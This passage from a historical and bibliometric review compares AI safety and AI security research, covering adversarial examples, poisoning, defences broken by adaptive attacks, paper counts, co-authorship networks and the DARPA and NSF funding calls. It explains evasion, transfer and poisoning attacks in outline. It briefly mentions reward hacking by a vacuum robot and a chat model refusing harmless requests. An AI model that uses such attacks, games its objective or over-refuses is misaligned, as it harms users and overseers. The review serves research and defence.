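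The scheme works well for classifying attacks, but it assumes that the system was given the right objective. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again leaks no secrets, stays available and runs intact software. Its designer gave it the wrong objective, and the scheme has no category for that mistake because it classifies failures by what an attacker violates. The specification problems at the centre of early safety research therefore lay outside the scheme security researchers used to describe their own field.

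### Adversarial examples in deep networks

The attacks that made the field famous came from researchers who were not working on security. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what deep networks (models with many layers of simple computing units) had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change how a network classified it. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. In one set of examples, a leading image classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

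Szegedy and colleagues called these pictures "adversarial examples", but they presented them as a counter-intuitive property of networks and did not describe an attacker with a motive. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, carefully chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as strong, made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

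Changes made to fool one network also fooled others, with error rates ranging from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks. This mattered for security because an attacker might not need a copy of the target.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only multiplication. Take a model that multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Let the weights have average size $m$, and let an attacker change each pixel by $\epsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every change pushes the total the same way, so the total moves by

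$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

A simple model can score a digit image by multiplying each of its 784 pixels by a weight and adding the results. If every weight has size 0.1, changing one pixel by 0.05 moves the total by only 0.005, but changing every pixel by that amount moves it by 3.92 when all the changes push in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.14. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model to have the same weakness.

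The explanation was influential, though it may be wrong about deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of it. If the explanation were right, a network's output should change almost linearly as an ordinary image changes into its adversarial version, but the experiments found more bends in that direction than in a random one. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, and the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it still works, so researchers kept using the attack whatever they thought of the explanation.

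Goodfellow and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence. It reduced the share of altered digits that one network misread from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, while training on random noise of the same size left errors at 86 to 90 per cent. The defence also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. But they tested it against the same fast attack they had used in training, and an attacker could use a slower, more effective one.

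Biggio and Roli were irritated by how people told this history. Many papers dated the field to 2014, although Biggio's own group had independently found a similar attack while trying to evade malware detectors, and work on spam was ten years old by then. They argued that newcomers had rediscovered several known results. By 2017, security research on learning systems therefore had a divide of its own, between people from computer security and people who came to attacks through an interest in how networks behave. The two groups also wanted different things from an adversarial example. Researchers studying how sensitive a network is look for the smallest change that fools it, while those testing whether a system is secure should assume that the attacker will use every change available to make the wrong answer as confident as possible.

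Security researchers also studied robots. Biggio and Roli describe an attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot trained to recognise 28 household objects. Altered pixels made it mistake a laundry detergent for a cup. One defence rejected images that were too unlike the training data, but it worked only against small changes. Larger changes made the detergent indistinguishable from a cup inside the network, though to a person it still looked nothing like one. The concern here was that somebody could make a robot misidentify an object, whereas Amodei and colleagues had asked whether a cleaning robot would pursue the right outcome.

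### A defence must survive an attacker who knows it

The security field's strictest rule is that a defence counts only if it survives an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows how the defence works. Barreno and colleagues adopted the core of this rule in 2006, when they assumed "as a standard security practice" that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues incorporated it by having the defender choose a method first and the attacker choose an attack afterwards, potentially with knowledge of that method. In a later paper Barreno, Nelson and colleagues reserved the term "secure learning" for methods that perform well in adversarial conditions.

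Biggio and Roli argue that testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge gives an upper limit on the damage, although few spammers have a copy of the filter they face. Keeping the filter secret offers only weak protection, because an attacker can often train a substitute model on similar data, find attacks that work on it, and then try them on the real target.

Sometimes the rule allows a proof. Barreno and colleagues considered a detector that draws a sphere of fixed size around the average of past network traffic and treats anything outside it as suspicious. The detector regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants a particular intrusion to pass can feed it borderline traffic to drag the sphere slowly towards that point. Let $N$ be the number of honest data points at the start, and let $D$ be the distance the sphere has to move, measured in multiples of its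 radius. An attacker who controls all later data still needs at least

$$N\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

points. With a thousand honest points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,718 malicious ones, and moving it by three radii takes at least 19,000 or so. The designer can state the price of an attack without guessing what any particular attacker will try.

Biggio and Roli point out that retraining a network on simulated attacks came with no such guarantee. Researchers could therefore judge that kind of defence only by attacking it, and a weak attack could make it look more robust than it was. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion attempt succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the files. They suspected that the detector's complicated, nonlinear way of separating files made it robust, but their attack was suited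 to simpler detectors. Biggio and colleagues then designed an attack for nonlinear models, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

Researchers also kept breaking defences for deep networks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to stop most attacks on image classifiers, and then got past ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a single machine learning conference. Most attacks use the model's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless to attackers, which stopped the standard attacks without removing the weakness.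 Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Carlini's later talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, showed how little had improved. A leading security conference had just published a defence with 92 per cent accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran its designers' own attack, accuracy rose to about 100 per cent, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. He estimated that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, and even the best defences had largely stopped improving after 2020. He was surprised that attacks on image classifiers are unusually easy to run, since anyone who can train a model can use nearly the same procedure to attack it.

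These failures suggest that designers are poor judges of their own defences. Someone who has spent a year building a defence has little reason to spend another year looking for an attack that breaks it. Security researchers learned from these failures to distrust untested claims of robustness, and that distrust was probably the most useful thing they had to offer safety researchers.

The rule can also be too strict for someone concerned mainly with accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that a defence which attackers had already bypassed could still make image classifiers considerably more robust to common corruptions such as blur.

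Carlini's talk connected the two concerns. He argued that if a determined adversary can't make a model fail in some way, chance won't either, so attacks are a good way to estimate the true worst case. The argument is sound for failures that the adversary could have caused, but a failed attack shows only that one adversary failed using the changes the test allowed. For example, a classifier that withstands tiny changes to pixels may still misread a stop sign in snow.

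### Who is the attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised their own field's work on those tiny changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they argued that most papers on defences had studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to start this line of work in 2014.

In the usual research setup, the attacker is given a picture and may change every pixel by a very small amount. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether real attackers face that limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can change it visibly, as long as people can still recognise what it shows. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify the attacker's goal and real limits first, then choose the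 rules to match. Hendrycks and colleagues made much the same complaint about malware three years later.

Some researchers reply that the tiny changes matter even if nobody uses them. Carlini conceded in his talk that an altered cat picture that a classifier labels "guacamole" is not a real threat, but he took it as evidence of something fundamental about how machine learning models fail. Qi and colleagues defend security researchers' more general habit of treating a broken protection as a failure in itself, without waiting to see what harm follows. They argue that the harm is likely to grow as machine learning moves into more important systems, and that it will help to have studied the weakness separately by then.

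Another reply is that some attackers were real. Biggio and Roli insisted that poisoning was more than an academic exercise and pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist remarks. They also mentioned accusations, which Kaspersky Lab denied, that the antivirus company had planted false examples to mislead its competitors' products. Tay is a doubtful example of an attack, and Qi and colleagues place it in a grey area because people sometimes feed a system bad inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

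Neither reply quite meets the objection. Tay and the spam wars show that people do attack learning systems, but those attacks didn't use imperceptible changes to images. If such images are mainly a way to learn how networks fail, much of this work was basic research on reliability described in security terms. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism seems right about a large part of the work on image classifiers, but much less so about the work on spam and malware, where the opponent and the constraints were clear from the start. The criticism also makes the boundary with safety harder to see, since research on why a classifier fails under small changes, with no attacker in mind, could as easily have been called safety as security.

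### Lists for people who run the systems

Researchers had also said little to the companies that would have to defend these systems. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, and 25 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine learning. Poisoning worried them most. The lack of tools might mean that companies were neglecting a serious danger, or that attacks were still so rare that ordinary security work deserved the money more. Interviews about readiness can't settle which, and the organisations were not a random sample. But the result does show that sixteen years of research had produced few habits or tools that practitioners considered part of their own work.

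Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the interviews, worked at Microsoft and had already helped write a catalogue for such readers. Microsoft produced the catalogue, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), with researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It listed eleven intentional failures, which an adversary causes, together with six unintentional ones, which happen without one.

The intentional half covers evasion, poisoning, model theft, membership inference, backdoors, and attacks through suppliers or ordinary software flaws. The unintentional half includes reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift, three of the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda. So by 2019 at least some security practitioners had read the safety literature and thought their colleagues should know about it. They separated the two subjects by whether the failure was intentional, as Brundage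 and colleagues had done from the safety side a year earlier.

The catalogue also shows how hard it could be to separate intentional failures from unintentional ones. It lists adversarial examples under the first and "natural adversarial examples" under the second. A model may make the same kind of mistake in both cases, and the engineer repairing it may not know whether anyone caused it on purpose.

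In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with other companies and universities. It was modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what hackers do, which security teams already consulted every day. Each column lists techniques for one stage of an attack, from gathering information about the target to doing the damage. Techniques specific to machine learning appear beside conventional ones such as using stolen accounts. The group added case studies, including Tay, to show that the entries were not just theoretical. MITRE later developed the matrix into a larger catalogue called ATLAS.

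The matrix was probably the better tool for security analysts because it started from work they already did. But it left out the unintentional machine learning failures in the earlier list, such as reward hacking.

### The two fields in 2022

By 2022 the agendas and surveys of the two fields shared three topics: robustness, backdoors and monitoring. On robustness, security researchers demanded that a defence survive an adaptive attacker, while safety researchers also cared about rare events that nobody had planned. Security researchers had treated backdoors as a form of poisoning before Hendrycks and colleagues brought them into the safety agenda. They had also long studied monitoring. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested that a sudden cluster of inputs near the line between "normal" and "intrusion" might reveal an attacker probing the system.

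The table shows which field each topic mainly belonged to. Some entries in the safety column are based only on Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda, which was broader than most safety research at the time.

| Topic | What AI safety researchers studied | What AI security researchers studied | Claimed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified goals | Side effects and reward hacking | Little; the scheme of violations has no place for it | Safety |
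| Oversight and exploration | Judging behaviour that is costly to check; learning without dangerous trials | Little | Safety |
| Distributional shift | New conditions that nobody created on purpose | Mostly changes that an attacker makes in response to the system | Mainly safety |
| Robustness | Rare events, altered inputs, and agents that exploit errors in a learned reward | Evasion by an attacker who knows the defence | Both |
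| Backdoors | Finding hidden behaviour before or during use | Poisoning that plants a chosen error | Both |
| Monitoring | Malicious users, unexpected abilities, false confidence | Signs of poisoning, evasion and probing | Both |
| Poisoning that spoils a whole model | Little | Loss of availability | Security |
| Model theft | Keeping dangerous models from spreading | Loss of the model's confidentiality | Mainly security |
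| Membership inference | Little; privacy counted as a neighbouring subject | Loss of the training data's confidentiality | Security |
| Detecting spam, malware and intruders | A proposed use of machine learning for cyber defence | The field's original application | Mainly security |

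## What counts of papers and citations show

Bibliometrics, which counts papers and the links between them, can show what researchers published, as opposed to what their agendas proposed. If AI safety and AI security were separate before 2023, their papers should mostly cite different earlier work, use different vocabulary and have different authors. There is reasonable evidence about citations, some about vocabulary and very little about authors. Nearly all of it comes from people measuring something else, usually the size of the AI safety field, so the results depend heavily on what each of them chose to count.

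### Eight clusters of papers

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that CSET had built from research databases. The map groups papers into clusters when many citations connect them. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on robustness, on interpretability (making a model's inner workings understandable to people) and on reward learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback instead of following a reward rule a designer wrote.

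They took search terms from three descriptions of the field, including DeepMind's 2018 scheme and the AGI safety review by Everitt and colleagues. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers contained one of the terms and at least half the papers were about AI. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, they cut the list to 13. They then judged a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped any where less than 40 per cent of the papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

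| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
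| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from human behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching and correcting robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The main text and the appendix give different estimates for two of the reward learning clusters, and Toner and Acharya don't explain why. Each estimate has a margin of about plus or minus ten percentage points, which could account for the gap between 62 and 59 but not the one between 81 and 56. All four figures are above the 40 per cent threshold, so the list of clusters is the same whichever estimates are right.

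The robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers, or 40 per cent of the total, and the reward learning clusters contain 4,039, or 27 per cent. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance gives about 5,640 relevant papers on robustness, compared with about 2,900 on reward learning using the main text's figures, or 2,550 using the appendix's. In this count of AI safety research, robustness, which was mostly work on attacks, was therefore about twice as large as reward learning, the area closest to the wrongly specified goals at the centre of the early safety agendas.

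"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 agenda on accidents, was in none of the eight clusters. Toner and Acharya came across it in a ninth, a mixture of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. Their search had missed this cluster because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. The most-cited work in it was *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. "Concrete Problems" came second, ahead of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines far more intelligent than people. The most-cited papers in the robustness clusters were the two that had introduced adversarial examples in deep networks. Citations therefore placed the best-known technical agenda in AI safety with books about the future, while research on adversarial examples formed a separate and much larger literature.

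This is probably the best evidence that the two fields had separate literatures. It also suggests that a division into two fields is too simple, because the reward learning clusters were separate from both. All three fell within research on human-robot interaction, and their most-cited works dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009, before any of the safety agendas. Toner and Acharya knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because they worried about badly specified goals. But much of the work in these clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making a robot more responsive to its user, and Toner and Acharya thought the topic fit awkwardly under the label "AI safety". Many of the people working on methods that safety researchers wanted may not have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

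The clusters show that the map put the literatures in different places, but not how separate they were. The sizes of the eight clusters add up to the total, so each paper appears in only one of them, however many groups of researchers cite it. A small literature next to a very large one may also end up in its own cluster even if its papers often cite the large one. Counting citations from one cluster to the other would be a better test, but Toner and Acharya don't report those counts. They call their work exploratory, and a major update of the map in August 2021 replaced the clusters they had used with similar ones.

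The robustness clusters also contain almost no papers from before 2014, so the earlier security research on spam and malware is presumably elsewhere on the map. Biggio and Roli criticised newcomers for overlooking that work, and those newcomers seem not to have cited it either.

### Words that occur together

The words researchers use together can also indicate whether fields are separate. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research found by 1 November 2023, so their sample covers the period before language models became the main subject. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. After reading these, they kept 383, excluding papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety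 motive or applied only to one narrow use.

Their software linked two terms whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract. The terms formed four groups. The largest was about people and society, with terms related to trust, accountability and health. Another was about safe reinforcement learning, the control of agents that must obey limits while they learn. A third was about ordinary classifiers that must handle noisy data. Adversarial attacks and defences formed a separate fourth group.

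Even among papers whose authors all claimed a safety motive, those about agents and those about attackers mostly used different words. That fits the agendas, in which safety researchers imagined robots and security researchers altered images. But it is weak evidence of separate communities, because the terms would still fall into different groups if the same person published on safe exploration one year and on poisoned data the next. Work on noisy data and adversarial examples also fell into different groups, although both deal largely with classifiers.

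Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. Noise and outliers came first, and adversarial attacks came sixth. Toner and Acharya, by contrast, found adversarial examples far ahead of everything else in robustness, but much of the difference comes from how the papers were found. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used no search term for attacks or security, so their search would have missed a paper on fooling malware detectors unless it also contained a word such as "robust". They also left out most preprints. The rankings of the other risks need care too, because "system misspecification", which came third, included privacy violations and models that are slow to retrain, which have little to do with a robot that follows a badly written reward rule.

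They argued that AI safety covers more than preventing human extinction and continues older kinds of safety engineering. They took the group of terms about attacks as a sign that cybersecurity had become an important part of technological safety. A researcher who had spent years on spam filters might describe the same papers as security research that happened to use the word "robust", and the term map can't be used to tell which description is right.

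Qi and colleagues made a much cruder count with a keyword search of *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models and the chat versions it had trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and all five uses of "security" were general ones unrelated to the security of AI. They concluded that developers' reports often paid little attention to the security way of thinking, so readers rarely got a systematic account of how well a model resisted attack.

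The sixty-to-one ratio overstates the point, because Meta's researchers used "safety" in labels that recur throughout the report, such as the "safety reward model" that scored answers and the "safety data" they trained on. They could also have tested the model against hostile users without calling it security. The meaning of "safety" in the report is more useful evidence than the count, and it was mainly about what the model would and wouldn't say. The appendix, for example, describes how the chat model learned to refuse requests for offensive content as the researchers added safety data, and how it also became too cautious about harmless requests, including one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". One company's report can't show how the whole industry wrote, but it suggests that by July 2023 "safety", rather than "security", had become the ordinary word for this work.

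### From 383 papers to 45,000

Published estimates of how much AI safety research exists differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Much of the difference comes from whether adversarial machine learning is counted as safety.

Toner and Acharya counted research on deliberate attacks as AI safety, although they defined AI safety as technical research that aims to identify and avoid *unintended* behaviour. They put attacks under robustness, and their search terms for robustness included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and even "machine learning security". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning. That reason is sensible, but it meant they searched directly for attacks and only indirectly for distributional shift, one of the main causes of accidents. They wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led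 researchers to neglect related problems. It may have, but their search would have made distributional shift look neglected in any case.

Two years earlier, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had also counted research on attacks as safety research. They divided technical safety into DeepMind's three parts, placed adversarial robustness under robustness, and searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the search terms for each topic until about 90 per cent of the sampled results were on that topic.

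The search terms were much stricter for some topics than for others. For adversarial robustness, the only term was "adversarial examples". A paper on interruptibility, the problem of building agents that people can safely stop, counted only if it also contained "AI" and "risk". A paper on distributional shift had to contain "artificial intelligence" and either "generalization" or "safety". The counts could therefore include papers on fooling image classifiers that never mentioned safety, and omit papers on switching off a robot.

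Juric and colleagues found strong growth in adversarial robustness research and much less attention to reward hacking and interruptibility. This difference is believable, given the agendas' different ages and the popularity of image classifiers, but its size depends partly on the search queries. The databases also lacked some safety research. Juric and colleagues mention the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the long-term risks of AI and had decided not to publish most of its work. Some of the papers they did count seem remote from both fields. For example, 929 had the keyword "fuzzy systems", an older technique for reasoning with vague categories.

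The largest estimate comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the Georgetown project that now publishes CSET's map. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's analysts trained a machine learning model to recognise articles on AI safety, which they deliberately defined broadly to include security and related concerns. They estimated that researchers released about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, estimated about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022. Its notable clusters of safety research included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO's analysts warn that their model makes mistakes.

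The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) defines safety more narrowly, as the ethical and responsible use of language models. It treats defending them from threats such as hacking, denial of service and data breaches as a separate subject, security. A count based on that definition would exclude some of the papers that ETO's model includes.

A 2026 classification also produced a much smaller count of safety papers. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class was mainly for work on misalignment and the most advanced systems, while reliability and explanation had a separate class. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2 per cent) in the safety class, including only 114 of the 16,042 papers from 2019 to 2022 (0.7 per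 cent).

Carlini estimated that there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples, so these conferences almost certainly accepted far more than 114 of them in four years, and most must have gone into other classes. Although the safety class was defined around misalignment, its largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which is about resisting attacks. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. The main reservation is that a language model classified the papers in 2026, and the people who wrote them in 2020 may not have been thinking about AI safety.

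| Who counted | Years covered | Papers counted as safety | Is adversarial machine learning included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | Yes, with security more generally |
| Toner and Acharya | Before August 2021 | 15,197 | Yes; the two clusters on attacks hold 35% of the papers |
| The 2026 conference classification | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | In part; 298 papers, or 13% |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Before November 2023 | 383 | Only if the paper gave safety as a motive |

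The counts also differ because they draw on collections of different sizes. ETO's analysts used a huge collection of articles, the 2026 classification covered only three conferences, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only what they could read and annotate. Shares of AI research are easier to compare than totals because they account for the size of the collection. ETO's share for 2018 to 2023 is about 2 per cent, and the conference classification's share for 2019 to 2023 is 0.9 per cent, which is lower but of the same order.

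Toner and Acharya's clusters show most clearly how much the count depends on including research on attacks, because the collection and the method stay the same. Removing the two clusters on adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors takes out 5,373 papers and leaves 9,824, most of them on interpretability and on robots that learn from people. A stricter reader might count only the ninth cluster, whose papers cite the safety agendas and related work. Toner and Acharya estimate that about 41 per cent of that cluster, or some 520 papers, was relevant to safety. The largest cluster on adversarial examples had about 4,230 relevant papers, eight times as many.

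Before 2023, figures could support describing AI safety either as a large technical field whose biggest topic was attacks or as a small one concerned with agents, goals and the distant future. The smaller field matches what most people who called themselves AI safety researchers were writing about, while the larger one includes thousands of papers whose authors might not have considered their work AI safety.

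### A shared cluster for language models

Georgetown's map now has a cluster with both "safety" and "security" in its title. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* identifies eight fast-growing clusters among the 84 relevant to both AI and cybersecurity. Each had at least 1,000 new articles in five years and faster recent growth than 90 per cent of all clusters. "Security and Safety of Language Models" grew the fastest of the eight, and its output had grown more over three years than that of 99.97 per cent of other clusters.

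Work on jailbreaks illustrates why papers on language models would bring the two literatures together. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse, so a paper about them has to describe both the training and the attack. The training comes from alignment research and the attack often comes from research on adversarial examples, so the paper is likely to cite both.

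The cluster is weaker evidence of a merger than its title suggests. ETO supplied the title, and the researchers in the cluster may still call themselves either safety or security researchers. The analysts also started with clusters relevant to cybersecurity, so their results would have left out a cluster of alignment papers unrelated to attacks. The current map groups articles by similar wording as well as by citations, so two sets of researchers who write about the same chatbots in similar language could be grouped together even if they rarely read each other's work.

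The new cluster also can't be compared cleanly with the clusters that Toner and Acharya found, because the map has changed since then and nobody seems to have traced what happened to the old clusters on adversarial examples and AI futures. The new cluster does show that there is a large, very fast-growing body of work that ETO could reasonably label with both "safety" and "security". None of the eight clusters in the 2022 brief would have suited that label, since the attack papers were largely about images and "Concrete Problems" was not in the same cluster.

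### Who writes with whom

Citations and vocabulary don't show whether the same people worked in both fields. Co-authorship would be better evidence, because writing a paper with somebody requires more contact than citing them. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI security researchers, though one may exist elsewhere.

The closest equivalent to a count of AI safety and AI security papers is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither. Of the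 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way and drew a tie between any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of ties were within one side. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but there is a simple explanation. Let $a$ be the number of ties between two safety authors, $b$ the number between two ethics authors and $c$ the number that cross the divide. Then

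$$\frac{a}{a+c}=0.735 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{b}{b+c}=0.682$$

so $a$ is about $2.77c$ and $b$ is about $2.14c$. The overall share within one side is

$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+c}\approx\frac{4.92}{5.92}\approx 0.831$$

Ties that cross between the two sides count against each side's percentage but only once in the overall figure, which is why the overall figure is higher. The exact match also implies that Roytburg and Miller left ties to authors with mixed records out of all three percentages. These 2,328 people, who had published on both sides or written mixed papers, were 51 per cent of the network. The 83.1 per cent therefore describes only the 2,236 people who had published on just one side.

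There was a real divide among the specialists. If those 2,236 people had chosen co-authors at random, about 51 per cent of their ties would have been between people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller also ruled out chance with tests in which they shuffled the labels or rewired the network.

Their figures on distance are less dramatic. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

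The data include security researchers, mostly without a separate label. The safety terms included "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "adversarial testing", and one of the twelve conferences was SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Of its 130 papers, 112 passed both filters and were counted as safety, ethics or mixed. But Roytburg and Miller told the language model to reject papers on protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats, and they included no general computer security conference. They describe AI security as a related field that adapts safety's concerns to present-day systems, although the security research came first.

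Their study therefore can't reveal a divide between safety and security, because it would record a collaboration between an alignment researcher and an expert on jailbreaks as a tie within safety. Researchers could adapt the method by adding the main computer security conferences, giving security its own list of terms, and comparing the years before 2023 with the years after. They would need to take care with words such as "robustness" and "backdoor", which both fields use. Assigning "adversarial example" to security would probably produce a sharp divide before 2023, while assigning it to safety might make much of that divide disappear.

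## Funding calls, workshops, careers and government institutes

Funders have to decide in advance which kinds of proposals they will accept, and sometimes they publish a list of those they will reject. Such lists are good evidence of where officials thought AI safety ended and AI security began.

### DARPA pays for defences

In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme on protecting machine learning from attackers. The call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), covered attacks that manipulate a model's inputs, including its training data, to make it behave wrongly.

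DARPA excluded "General noise robustness for ML models" from GARD. It reasoned that an attacker can reliably produce an input that most models of noise would treat as too unlikely to matter. The difference between average loss and worst loss had become an eligibility criterion for funding. DARPA also excluded data theft, attacks on privacy and the ordinary cybersecurity of systems that happen to use machine learning. GARD therefore covered evasion and poisoning but not the attacks on confidentiality that security researchers also studied.

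The agency planned to score defences by how much accuracy they restored. Let $N$ be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it and $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defence. Let $M$ be its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and $B$ the same with an existing defence. The two main scores were

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The left-hand score is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The right-hand score is the accuracy the new defence recovers divided by the accuracy the old one recovers. Suppose an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 5 per cent, an existing defence brings it back to 35, and a new one brings it back to 50. The scores are 45/90, or 0.5, and 45/30, or 1.5. These scores would have met DARPA's first-year goals for images, 0.3 and 1.3, but not its final-phase goals, 0.95 and 3.

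The final goals were ambitious for a field that DARPA itself described as increasingly pessimistic, and they could be met only if existing defences were weak. Even a defence that restored all the lost accuracy could score above 3 on the comparison only if the existing defence restored less than a third of it. For sound and video the final goal was 100, which required an existing defence that restored less than one per cent.

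GARD partly addressed Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers. DARPA wanted every test to have its own threat model and limits on both attacker and defender, and it asked for physical attacks such as stickers on street signs. But it told the teams building defences to rely on published attacks and not to invent new ones. The team running the tests would add attacks as other researchers published them. This was weaker than the security field's own test, in which the attacker adapts to the defence.

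DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, lists what the programme produced for other researchers: a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox, a dataset of physical attacks and some deliberately typical defences to practise on. These are useful tools for finding out whether a defence works.

### The NSF leaves attackers out

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes the opposite exclusion, ending its list of exclusions with "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, issued the call in February 2023 with two philanthropic funders, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had supported research on the risks of advanced AI for years. Together, the three funders offered $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million for each project.

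The NSF did want research on robustness, rare disasters, unfamiliar conditions and human error. Its example of a silent failure was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the problem of wrongly specified goals from the 2016 safety agenda. It also wanted researchers to assume "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" operating conditions, so applicants had to consider bad cases that nobody had caused on purpose. DARPA had taken the opposite approach four years earlier, when it offered to fund work on robustness against attackers but excluded noise.

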